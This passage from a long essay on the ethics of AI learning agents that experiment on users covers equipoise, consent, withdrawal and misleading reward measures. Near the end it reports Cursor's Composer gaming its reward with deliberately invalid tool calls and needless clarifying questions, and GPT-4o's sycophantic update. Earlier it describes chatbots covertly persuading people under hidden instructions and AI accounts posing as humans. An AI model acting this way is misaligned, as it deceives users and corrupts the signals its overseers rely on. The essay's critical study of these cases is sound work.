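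On this view, the best time to run a trial is when opinion is roughly evenly split. If experts consider a yes or a no equally likely, the answer provides one bit of information on average. If they are already 90 per cent sure, it provides 0.47 bits, and if they are 99 per cent sure, 0.08. This is consistent with Baas and colleagues' claim that equipoise does not require an even split, because a trial can be permissible when opinion is split 90–10 and still be a poor use of patients.

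Kuaishou's systems resemble a trial that never ends, because they keep inventing new arms. Kimmelman's version of equipoise could apply to decisions outside medicine.

### Duties without a doctor

Some medical research already takes place without a doctor-patient relationship. A cluster trial randomises whole groups, such as schools, communities or medical practices, and the researchers may never treat anyone in them. Binik and colleagues asked whether equipoise could apply to these trials, since most writers derive it from the doctor's fiduciary duty. A fiduciary duty arises when one person can't protect their own interests and entrusts them to someone with more knowledge or power. For cluster trials, Binik and colleagues derive equipoise from the relationship between citizens and the state instead. Citizens who volunteer for research contribute to a public good and trust the state to protect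 them in return. The state protects them partly through ethics committees, which check whether experts would disagree about which arm is better.

That argument fits commercial learning agents badly because their users haven't volunteered, the company may keep what it learns, and often no ethics committee is involved. The fiduciary argument fits some of these agents better. Someone who asks a sleep app about insomnia relies on the operator's knowledge, much as a patient relies on a doctor's, especially if the app encourages this, while someone who scrolls past a banner advertisement doesn't. London's principle of equal regard covers both people because it requires no special relationship.

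Most of the new displays that shopkeepers try every week without asking an expert would meet this standard. Experts compare an arm with the other options the operator could readily provide, so if two displays are equally good for the customer, they can recommend either. A display that hides the cheaper brand would fail. Price experiments are a harder case, because everyone agrees that the customer who pays more is worse off. Perhaps honesty is enough there, since buyers and sellers openly have opposed interests over price, but that reasoning doesn't cover an agent that offers advice or help.

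### Who can judge an agent's options

Theoretical equipoise would forbid nearly all exploration by a learning agent. Suppose an agent using Thompson's rule starts with flat beliefs about two arms, and the first person gets A and does well. The probability that A is better rises from one half to two thirds. Because the agent now favors A, it would have to give everyone A until that probability returned to exactly one half. This is the greedy policy, which can get stuck on the worse arm.

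London's objection to treating a trial as a single believer doesn't apply to a learning agent, because the agent does compute its odds of assigning people to each arm from one set of beliefs. London's claim that any odds over admissible arms are permissible can still apply, but only if someone other than the agent judges which arms are admissible.

Other AI agents may not be suitable judges. The panel in Kuaishou's A/B Agent scores strategies on criteria such as technical soundness and novelty, which are poor guides to what is good for a shopper. Panel members that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes. London values disagreement among experts partly because it makes a community less likely to settle on a false answer, and several copies of one model provide little of that protection. A panel of independent systems that judged only the person's interests could be useful if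 its judgements had proved reliable.

Clinical equipoise is easiest to apply to AI agents where a relevant profession already exists. For example, the agent in the sleep app might try different advice on people with insomnia. Sleep clinicians could honestly disagree about whether a person should start with relaxation exercises or a strict limit on time in bed. If they do, the agent may try both and adjust the odds of recommending each as it learns.

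No comparable profession studies how a chatbot should greet people. Binik and colleagues' version of the test helps a little, because it asks whether experts would disagree if the evidence were widely known. The experts need not have debated the question yet, as long as some people are competent to judge it. If the choice is purely a matter of taste, the users are the experts. The ethicist Arthur Schafer made a similar argument in medicine, that a patient's values could restore equipoise when the doctor had a preference. Freedman objected that a competent doctor shouldn't offer a treatment that, in the doctor's own judgement, is inferior for that patient. This objection has little force when the choice is between a brisk greeting and a chatty one. But if a chatbot's tone flatters a lonely person into talking all night, a psychologist may have good reason to object even though the person enjoys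 it.

The experts must also be uncertain about which option is better for the person it is tried on. Suppose an online shop tests whether it earns more when the box for travel insurance is already ticked. Its staff may honestly not know, since some customers will pay without noticing and others will leave in annoyance. By Miller and Brody's distinction, the shop has an honest null hypothesis about revenue but lacks equipoise, because hardly anyone would recommend the ticked box for the customer's own good.

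### Options that nobody has seen before

These points lead to a norm. Let $A(x)$ be the set of arms that are admissible for a person with characteristics $x$, and let $\pi(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the agent gives that person arm $a$. The norm requires that

$$\pi(a\mid x)=0\quad\text{whenever } a\notin A(x)$$

The agent may choose among the options in the set with any odds. The set depends on the person, as the clinical judgment principle implies. Limiting time in bed makes people drowsier at first, which may be acceptable for an office worker but not for a lorry driver. If the agent doesn't know someone's job, it has to ask or use only advice admissible for both.

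The set of options that may be tried also changes as results come in, and an allocation rule won't necessarily drop an arm that no longer belongs in it. Some designers guarantee every arm a minimum share of participants so that the agent keeps learning. With a minimum of 1 per cent and 100 million users, a million people would still get an arm that every expert had rejected. Experts therefore have to be able to remove an arm entirely.

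A learning agent can also invent an option that no expert has considered. The absence of objections doesn't make the option admissible, because equipoise requires experts to disagree about it, and they haven't yet considered it. Freedman's account requires a new treatment to have some evidence that would lead experts to favour it. An agent could gather such evidence in stages like Kimmelman's, first checking in simulations or with volunteers whether the option is worth pursuing. Only then would experts consider whether ordinary users may receive it.

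Nobody could do this for every sentence an agent writes, so experts would have to approve kinds of options. Sleep clinicians might allow any bedtime within certain hours, with a minimum time in bed, for adults who don't drive for work. The agent could then vary the bedtime and the wording. Advice to stay awake all night to reset the body clock would fall outside the limits and need separate approval. A false claim that the user's sleep is already improving would be harder to catch, because it breaks none of the limits on hours. It might get people to follow the advice, but clinicians would not recommend lying. The approval must therefore cover how the agent may persuade people as well as what it may advise.

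Reading a sample of the agent's messages is a weak substitute for such limits. If experts read 300 randomly chosen messages and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 are bad. For Cursor's Tab, 1 per cent of a day's requests would be about four million. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a million are bad, the experts would have to read about three million messages without finding a bad one, and start again whenever the model changed. This may not matter much for Tab, because a programmer can reject a poor suggestion at a glance. Bad medical advice can do more damage before anyone notices, so an agent that gives medical advice should have much less freedom to invent.

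London's argument is also weaker for invented options. London argues that stopping a trial protects nobody, because patients might get B anyway from doctors who believe in it. But nobody outside the app would give a user an option that its agent has just invented, so without the experiment the user would get the usual advice. An invented option should therefore be both admissible and within the limit on each person's expected loss. If reasonable experts disagree about the loss, the operator should use the most pessimistic of their estimates. This caution could have blocked the trials of the artificial lung, but for most software the usual option is fairly safe, so waiting for better evidence does much less harm.

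The norm would restrict a common practice. Companies sometimes keep a small group of users on an old version for months after releasing a new one, to measure long-term effects. This is acceptable while informed people still disagree about which version is better for users. Once they agree that the new version is better, the group is in the same position as the patients who get a placebo in Miller and Brody's example. Their framework suggests that the company could continue if the loss is small and the people in the group know about it and have agreed to it.

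## Consent to being learned from

People can agree to bear a small loss for the benefit of others, but clicking a button does not always count as agreement. Valid consent usually requires that the investigator disclose what will happen and what could go wrong, and that the person understand this, choose voluntarily, and be free to leave later without penalty. Consent does not replace the limits already described. A sleep app must not give someone advice that every clinician rejects, even if the person ticked a box.

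Understanding is the consent requirement that investigators most often fail to meet. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, report that patients have a limited grasp of even the basic components of what they sign. *Patient understanding and acceptability of an early lung cancer diagnosis trial* reports that patients mostly did not understand randomisation, even though patients and members of the public had helped design the materials. Some thought a clinical assessment had decided their group. The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Tam and colleagues, who found that people failed to understand randomisation and placebos, and that this had not changed in 30 years.

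### Odds that change after the form is written

In a fixed trial, the consent form can give the odds of each treatment and stay correct throughout. Under Thompson's rule, any single figure on the form would soon be wrong. In the earlier example, the chance of being assigned to arm A rose from 50 to 90 per cent within nine people.

Sim points out that participants would have to understand that the odds of assignment can shift toward the worse treatment, and that they may still be assigned to the treatment that is doing worse so far. Sim also thinks investigators should keep updating this information for new recruits and people already enrolled, since evidence strong enough to change the odds is presumably strong enough to share.

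Telling participants which treatment is ahead could damage the trial. People who learn that they are in the losing arm may drop out or lose heart, and doctors who know which treatment is ahead may recruit or assess patients differently. Investigators can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for consent to the rule for assigning treatments instead of the current odds. They can explain that a computer starts with equal chances and then favours whichever treatment is doing better, that it may favour the wrong one, and that anyone may still get the other treatment. This explanation stays true as the odds change. Clinical equipoise supports this approach, because a few results can move the odds without changing any doctor's recommendation. Investigators would then owe participants an update when something happens that the rule didn't cover, such as the discovery of a new risk.

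A learning agent's options are harder to describe when the agent invents them. Nobody can list in advance what Cursor's Composer will do when a new version may arrive in five hours. The operator can still describe the limits on how the agent varies its behaviour, which are the same limits experts have to approve. If the operator can't state those limits in words a user would understand, the user has nothing definite to agree to.

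### Does adapting cure a misconception or feed it?

About forty years ago, researchers asked participants in a randomised trial of a psychiatric drug how their treatment would be assigned. One replied, "I hope it isn't by chance", and expected that each participant would probably get the medication they needed. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of the therapeutic misconception to this study. The therapeutic misconception is a participant's false belief that their assignment was chosen for their personal benefit. A related error is therapeutic misestimation, which means overestimating the likely benefit or underestimating the risk. For example, a violinist may understand what a trial is for and still badly underestimate the chance that a drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips.

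Many volunteers believe that a clinical trial exists to improve their own health, but investigators design most trials to answer a scientific question, so any benefit to a participant is a matter of luck. Years of explaining this to volunteers had done little good when William Meurer, Roger Lewis and Donald Berry proposed adaptive trials as a partial remedy, in an article whose opening appears in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Viewpoints* (2012). They wanted to make the belief truer by giving participants "a greater chance of receiving superior treatments", a phrase Berry quoted and defended in 2025.

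Sim replies that the misconception is about individual care. The participant thinks that someone chose a treatment to suit their needs, when the adaptive rule assigned it based on how earlier patients fared. Better odds of getting the better treatment don't make that belief any truer, and telling participants that the computer assigns more people to the better treatment may even strengthen it. Participants in the losing arm would be the most mistaken. Those in the winning arm may also take its provisional lead as proof that their treatment is better.

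Hey (2019), in *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, argues that investigators should not present adaptation as an advantage to participants at all. Every arm has to be consistent with equipoise, so in Hey's view nobody gains or loses by landing in one arm or another. This goes too far. Experts may not yet know which arm is better, but one of them may be, and adaptation puts more people on it on average. The gain is small, however. In the simulated trials described earlier, with success rates of 25 and 35 per cent, Thompson's rule kept 47 more of the 200 patients off the worse arm than a coin toss did, on average. The average patient's chance of success therefore rises by

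$$\frac{47}{200}\times(0.35-0.25)\approx 0.024$$

or from 30 per cent to a little over 32. An honest consent form could mention a benefit of about that size. Meurer, Lewis and Berry are right that adaptation makes a hope of benefit more reasonable, and Sim is right that it does nothing for the belief in a personal choice.

Some designs make the choice partly personal. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial that Heynemann and colleagues describe, sorted patients into five groups by the biology of their tumours and used those groups to set the odds of each treatment. A contextual bandit does the same with far more information about each person, so someone who thinks that an app picked a lesson for them is often right, but not when the agent is exploring. In the earlier example, a ninth person assigned to arm B gets an option that the agent estimates has a 10 per cent chance of being the best. If the app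 labels it "recommended for you", the operator has created the misconception, so an agent should never present an exploratory choice as its best advice.

### What people agree to

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency department patients at a Michigan hospital, none diagnosed with a stroke, and a relative or friend of each. They asked everyone to imagine that the patient had had a stroke and to choose between the standard clot-dissolving drug and a trial of an experimental treatment. The two descriptions of the trial differed only in whether the odds of getting each treatment stayed at 50:50 or adapted to the results.

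| | Fixed odds | Adaptive odds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would join | 21.5% | 58% |
| Relatives and friends who would choose the trial | 13.5% | 50% |
| Pairs who gave the same answer | 74% | 49% |

If the two people in each pair had answered independently, 50 per cent of pairs would have agreed about the adaptive trial. The companions' answers were therefore no guide to what the patients wanted. This matters because more than a third of stroke patients can't make the decision themselves. Yada, Samawi and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Understanding how the informed consent process influences the decision to participate* that families may find adaptive trials hard to understand when deciding for a patient.

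The table probably exaggerates the appeal of adaptive odds, since each person heard both descriptions, apparently with the fixed trial first, and the adaptive one may have sounded like an improvement. In another experiment, 418 emergency patients each learned about only one design, from a video and a consent form. Of those told about the adaptive trial, 67.3 per cent agreed to take part, compared with 54.5 per cent of those told about the fixed one. People generally understood the designs, so preferring the adaptive trial need not be a mistake. Someone with little to lose may sensibly accept any improvement in the odds. But these patients were fairly healthy and only imagining a stroke, and as of 2023, according to Heynemann and colleagues, nobody had examined how participants in actual trials understand this kind of adaptive randomisation.

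People can prefer consent wording that misleads them. *Consumer perspectives on simplified, layered consent* reports on a short consent form for a low-risk adaptive trial. Most of the people consulted preferred a statement that those who join later "have a better chance of getting a better treatment". That is true on average, but it omits that assignment is still random, and Hey objects to this kind of sentence.

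### Lighter forms of consent

A full consent process can cost more than a harmless study is worth. Medicine has developed several alternatives.

| Form | How it works | When its defenders accept it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Nobody asks the participants | The risk is minimal, asking is impracticable and the study doesn't harm their rights or welfare | Someone else judges the risk, and participants can't refuse |
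| Broad consent | A person agrees once to a range of future studies | The range has clear limits and someone oversees each use | Nobody can be informed about a study that nobody has planned |
| Short consent within ordinary care | A doctor explains the study during a normal appointment and records the answer | Both treatments are standard and the study adds little risk or burden | Patients may find it hard to refuse their own doctor, or may take the study for care |
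| Notice with opt-out | The institution announces the study and includes everyone who doesn't object | The risk is low and the institution is open about its research | Silence may mean that the person never saw the notice |

Scott Kim and Franklin Miller proposed the short consent within ordinary care in 2014, partly because they thought it was wrong to randomise patients without asking, even when both treatments were standard. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy Kass argued the same year that notice alone could be enough for some low-risk comparisons in a hospital that is open about learning from its patients. The two groups disagree about whether patients are entitled to refuse the random choice itself. Patients do seem to have that right, at least where asking is easy, since some care how a doctor picks their drug.

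Public preferences about consent vary with the medical setting. *A rapid review of community engagement and informed consent processes* summarises a survey by Gobat and colleagues, in which roughly 6,800 people were asked to imagine adaptive trials during a flu-like pandemic. For a trial in primary care, 58.4 per cent preferred to give written consent beforehand, and 34.2 per cent thought a simpler procedure acceptable. For a trial in intensive care, 41.2 per cent preferred deferred consent, in which doctors begin the treatment and ask afterwards, and 38.6 per cent preferred that someone else consent for the patient first.

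An operator can rarely justify a waiver of consent on the ground that asking is impracticable. Reaching thousands of patients takes staff and time, but an operator can show a question to every user with little of either. It has a better argument that repeated requests would tire users. The Bing user who was in about fifteen experiments at once would have faced fifteen requests, and would soon have clicked through them without reading. Broad consent suits this situation, provided that the operator describes the kinds of things it will vary and asks again before it tries anything else.

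### Can terms of service count?

The Facebook experiment mentioned earlier ran for one week in January 2012. The company's software held back some posts with positive words from some participants' news feeds and some posts with negative words from others'. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people's own posts shifted in the same direction, by roughly one emotional word in a thousand. Facebook told the participants nothing beforehand, and most of those who learned of the experiment did so from the news. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock treated the participants' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent.

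Agreeing to Facebook's policy met none of the four requirements for consent. The policy didn't mention research until Facebook added the word four months after the experiment. Few people read such policies, and anyone who refused could not have an account. People who didn't know about the experiment could leave it only by leaving Facebook.

Michelle Meyer and others pointed out that an ethics committee might reasonably have waived consent because the risk looked small. That is a better defence than the appeal to the data policy, though an average over hundreds of thousands of people can't rule out a bad week for someone who was already depressed. It also doesn't justify telling participants nothing afterwards, since Facebook could have sent each of them an explanation once the week was over without affecting the result.

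Terms of service could count as broad consent to harmless variation if the operator put the relevant part where people would see it, wrote it plainly, and let them refuse it and still use the service, which would effectively make that part a separate notice.

### People who never signed up for anything

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From late 2024 until early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there that posted more than 1,700 comments. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers used a second model to guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and tailored some comments to those guesses. In over two thirds of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or tailored its argument to the other person's identity.

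The researchers didn't tell the members about the study in advance, although the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. They informed the moderators after collecting the data, and the moderators told everyone else in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After protests, the researchers agreed not to publish.

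The researchers had argued that people behave naturally only if they don't know about the experiment, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion using old conversations from the same forum, without posting anything there. That method is less realistic, but it shows that the researchers could have learned something without deceiving the members.

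The instructions to the guessing model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and that the model didn't need to worry about ethics. Training a model to refuse such work without consent offers little protection if an operator can just claim that everyone has agreed, so there has to be evidence of consent that the operator can't fabricate.

Many learning agents will deal with people who have no relationship with the operator. A purchasing agent may try different phrasings on suppliers to see which brings the lowest price, and Bohrnsen's agents tested political advertisements on whoever happened to be on Instagram. The agent's user can't consent for the people it contacts. The agent must tell those people truthfully what it is, and must not invent a life story or build a profile from their past posts. It should also tell them if it is trying out approaches on them, and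 stop when they ask. The limit on each person's loss applies to them in full, and there is a case for setting it lower because they get none of the benefit. In a forum, the moderators must also give permission, but their permission can't replace honesty towards the members.

### When telling people would spoil the result

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, asked for consent but hid the feature they wanted to test. They built a chatbot and recruited voters to use it for everyday tasks. Before people joined, the researchers told them about the study's length, the payments, how to get started and "the possibility of exposure to persuasive information". After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction headed "Private confidential goals" told the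 chatbot to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. The paper does not mention a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants afterwards what they concealed.

Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end, moved them by 0.36. The hidden arguments were hard to notice. People who received them rated the chatbot only 0.13 standard deviations higher on whether it was trying to persuade them, compared with 1.55 for the open conversation. They became a little less willing to keep using it in future, but used it about as much during the eight weeks. The right to leave does little to protect people who can't tell what is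 being done to them. The size of an effect is therefore a poor measure of how badly an experiment treats someone, since the open conversation moved opinions much more but let people see that they were in an argument and respond to it.

An earlier test on the same participants is more troubling. For nine days in July 2026, whenever social media came up, the chatbot told a randomly chosen group that it was good for mental health and avoided volunteering the harms. Another group got a balanced account. The chatbot was instructed to drop the argument if someone seemed distressed. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at the time, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 about nine weeks after the test. Participants kept a slightly slanted view for weeks, though a short message might have corrected it.

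Velez and colleagues also changed the study's plan after people had consented. Five weeks into the main experiment, only a third of the target group had encountered a mention of basic income. They then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings for the subject, and the share rose to 60 per cent. Participants had consented to possible "persuasive information", which arguably covered the change but was broad enough to cover almost anything else.

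The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure if the research truly needs it, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. David Wendler and Franklin Miller suggested a further safeguard called authorised deception, in which researchers tell participants in advance that they will be misled about something and explain the deception at the end. The chatbot study came close to this. The researchers could have warned participants more clearly that the chatbot might be following hidden instructions for the study, without revealing the topic or direction.

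Another possibility is to describe the hidden experiment to a separate sample of similar people and ask whether they would have minded. Such a survey is useful for vetoing an experiment, but it can't identify which users would refuse. If 95 per cent of the sample approve and the experiment then runs on a million users, about 50,000 of them would probably have said no. The Michigan interviews suggest that even close relatives can't reliably pick them out.

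Commercial operators should rarely need any of this. A pupil who knows that a tutor varies its hints, for example, can still learn from them. If a message works only on people who don't know its purpose, it probably works by bypassing their judgement, and an independent expert would struggle to recommend it as good for them.

### What the operator has to disclose

The amount of disclosure should rise with what a person could lose.

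| What the agent varies | Before the experiment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless features, such as layout or the order of a menu | A standing notice, with a switch that turns experiments off | A public summary of the results |
| Help that people rely on, where they could lose a little, such as hints or reminders | A short explanation on first use and an easy way to refuse | On request, a record of what the person received |
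| Advice about health or money, or attempts to change moods or beliefs | Explicit agreement, separate from the terms of service | A prompt explanation of anything the operator concealed |

In the two lower rows, the explanation has to cover the rule as well as the fact of the experiment. A sleep app could tell its users that it tries different advice on different people, within limits set by sleep clinicians, and gradually favours whatever works better. It would also say that some users will get advice that has done less well so far, that the results mainly help later users, and that anyone can switch to the standard programme. It should also disclose the reward, because people who would happily help find out what improves sleep might refuse to help find out what keeps them opening the app at night.

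### Leaving after the model has learned

A patient who leaves a trial stops the experimental treatment and can refuse further data collection, but investigators usually keep the results they already have. When someone leaves a learning agent's experiment, the agent should at least stop experimenting on them and learning from them. They should then get the standard version of the service or the agent's current best option, because losing the service or getting a deliberately neglected version would penalize them for leaving.

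Undoing what the agent has already learned is harder. With a simple bandit algorithm, the operator can subtract a result. If the ninth person in the earlier example got arm A, did badly and then withdrew, removing that failure would raise the next person's chance of getting A from 82 back to 90 per cent. But the algorithm may already have assigned the tenth person at the lower odds and recorded their result.

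An operator can't even subtract one person's data from a model like Composer, because each training cycle mixes many people's reactions into the same weights. Removing one programmer after two months would mean going back to the version from before they joined and repeating up to 288 cycles. The operator couldn't repeat them exactly, because everyone else was reacting to versions that this programmer's data had helped to produce. Engineers can sometimes approximately reduce one person's influence on a model, but that is weaker than a promise to remove it.

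Removing results can also harm other people. Suppose 100 pupils get a lesson that half of them fail, and half of those who fail withdraw their results. The recorded pass rate is then 50 out of 75, or 67 per cent. If fewer pupils withdraw their results for a better lesson with a true pass rate of 70 per cent, the agent may have difficulty telling the two lessons apart and keep giving the worse one to new pupils.

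When a person withdraws, an operator may keep what its model has already learned from them if it told them it would before they agreed, deletes the stored records that identify them, and has checked that the model can't reproduce their private information. It should not promise to erase everything if it can't.

An operator that never obtained the consent its experiment required has no permission to use what it learned. The Zurich researchers gave up their publication, and a company would do the equivalent by discarding the improved model and returning to the last version from before the experiment. That may be expensive, but otherwise an operator could skip consent and keep what it gained.

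## Whether the measured outcome tracks the person's welfare

The case for shifting people towards the better-performing arm assumes that this arm is better for them. A trial or a learning agent can measure only which arm scores higher on the outcome it records. In the earlier lesson example, that outcome was passing a test, which is close to what pupils want from a lesson. A click, a purchase or a high rating may be much further from what a user wants.

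If the measure is misleading, adaptive assignment does more harm than assigning people by coin toss. In the simulated trials described earlier, Thompson's rule assigned an average of 147 out of 200 patients to the arm with the higher recorded success rate. If that arm were the harmful one, an average of 47 more patients would receive it than under equal odds.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as a measurement that stands in for whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. The target outcome is the one people care about. A trial might measure blood pressure after two months instead of waiting for strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of years of life. Depending on the disease and the definition, between 17 and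 78 per cent of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper, but short, small trials provide less evidence about harm.

The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, but the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* points out that nobody had verified that this prevented sudden deaths. CAST randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked for all of them as measured by the surrogate. The investigators gave 755 patients encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo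 (8.3 and 3.5 per cent). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs early.

If CAST had been an adaptive trial with suppressed beats as the reward, it would soon have assigned patients heavily to the drugs. If 90 per cent of the 1,498 patients had received them and the death rates had been the same, about 118 patients would have died, rather than the 89 who did.

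Extra beats did predict death, but a damaged heart can cause both. A drug that removes the beats may leave the damage and add a danger of its own. In 1989, the year the investigators stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition for trusting a surrogate. If $Z$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the target outcome, then

$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, we should learn nothing more about the target from knowing which treatment they had. If extra beats had met this condition, the patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo, because they had fewer extra beats.

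Few surrogates meet such a strict condition, so researchers often look across many trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the target most. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that the evidence has to come from randomised trials because, in ordinary medical records, a patient's general health can affect the choice of treatment, the surrogate and survival. The US Food and Drug Administration also accepts surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit when it grants accelerated approval. Some later trials failed to confirm that treatments approved in this way prolonged life, or found the opposite.

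Such evidence covers only the kinds of patients and treatments in the trials. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors extended CAST's finding of harm from heart attack patients to people with different heart conditions. Generalizing from favorable evidence about a surrogate requires the same caution, especially when an agent keeps inventing new options.

### Quick results favour shallow measures

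Suppose a sleep app gains 1,000 users a day and measures its advice by how well they sleep three months later. It will have advised about 90,000 people before it has any results to learn from. If it uses a rating from the next morning, it will have advised only 1,000. Designers therefore have a strong reason to choose a quick measure. Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, according to Jackson and colleagues, and A/B Agent's rounds lasted one or two days, so neither system can respond to an effect that takes a month to appear.

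*Using Adaptive Bandit Experiments to Increase and Investigate Engagement in Mental Health* (Kumar, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-week programme of text messages for 1,100 people recruited through the charity Mental Health America. A contextual bandit chose features of the messages, such as whether to explain the reason for an exercise or include a link. Its reward came from clicks and users' 1-to-5 ratings of how helpful the messages were, measures the researchers chose in order to "optimize content quickly". The system also recorded a score for psychological distress, but used it to tailor messages, not to measure whether they had helped.

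Kumar and colleagues reasonably say that people have to engage with such a programme to benefit from it, though engagement isn't enough. But users rated only 9.54 per cent of the 8,521 choices the system made. Nearly four in five users never rated anything, and someone too depressed to reply had no influence on what the bandit learned.

The distress scores could have provided a slower check if the study had kept each person on either the bandit or random selection with equal odds for the whole programme. Instead, the system chose at random between the two methods each time it picked an option, so most users got a mixture. Comparing their distress after eight weeks therefore could not show whether the bandit had helped.

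### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them regardless of the merits.

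The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided the users' reactions outweighed the testers' concerns. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

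OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, pay more attention to its testers' impressions, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and sometimes let volunteers try a version first.

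Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that users in the A/B tests preferred the answers of the April version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI went back to the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called too sycophantic as well.

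Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often the chatbot caused the crisis. Even so, an A/B test would probably have missed such harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test on 10,000 users, that would be seven people, so whatever happened to them would hardly change the average rating.

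The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. GPT-5, released that August, was less flattering, and outside experts judged it safer. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that this safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In its defence, OpenAI says people return because they find ChatGPT useful. This treats daily use as a surrogate for benefit. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives some reason to doubt that it is one. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this could be because unhappy people use it more.

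OpenAI's staff decided to release HH, so they could have acted on the testers' doubts. If an agent had been releasing each version that scored well, those doubts would have had no effect unless someone had built in a way to stop the agent.

### Broken calls and needless questions

Composer exploited faults in how Cursor calculated its reward. The model works partly by calling tools, for example to open a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, because this avoided a bad score. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0. With a 30 per cent chance of success, a real attempt scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so an invalid call scores higher. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

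Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Such questions are sometimes useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The share of replies containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that real users also make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a programmer with work to finish is less likely to accept the result, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model.

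The argument is fairly convincing for code, because programmers usually find out if it doesn't work. Cursor also measured whether edits stayed in the user's code, which is slower and more informative than measuring whether the user first accepted them. But users' annoyance wasn't enough to correct either fault. Cursor was discarding the examples that would have penalised the broken calls, and it found the needless questions through its own monitoring. The argument also depends on users disliking being cheated, though many of those who tried HH preferred it. An operator still needs to find out whether the reward captures what users want.

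### A formula with no term for the shopper

Kuaishou's A/B Agent gives each version $v$ that it tests on shoppers a utility score. Jiang and colleagues define it as

$$U(v)=\sum_{j\in\text{core}}w_j\,\widetilde{\Delta y}_j-\lambda\sum_{k\in\text{guard}}w_k\max\bigl(0,-\widetilde{\Delta y}_k\bigr)$$

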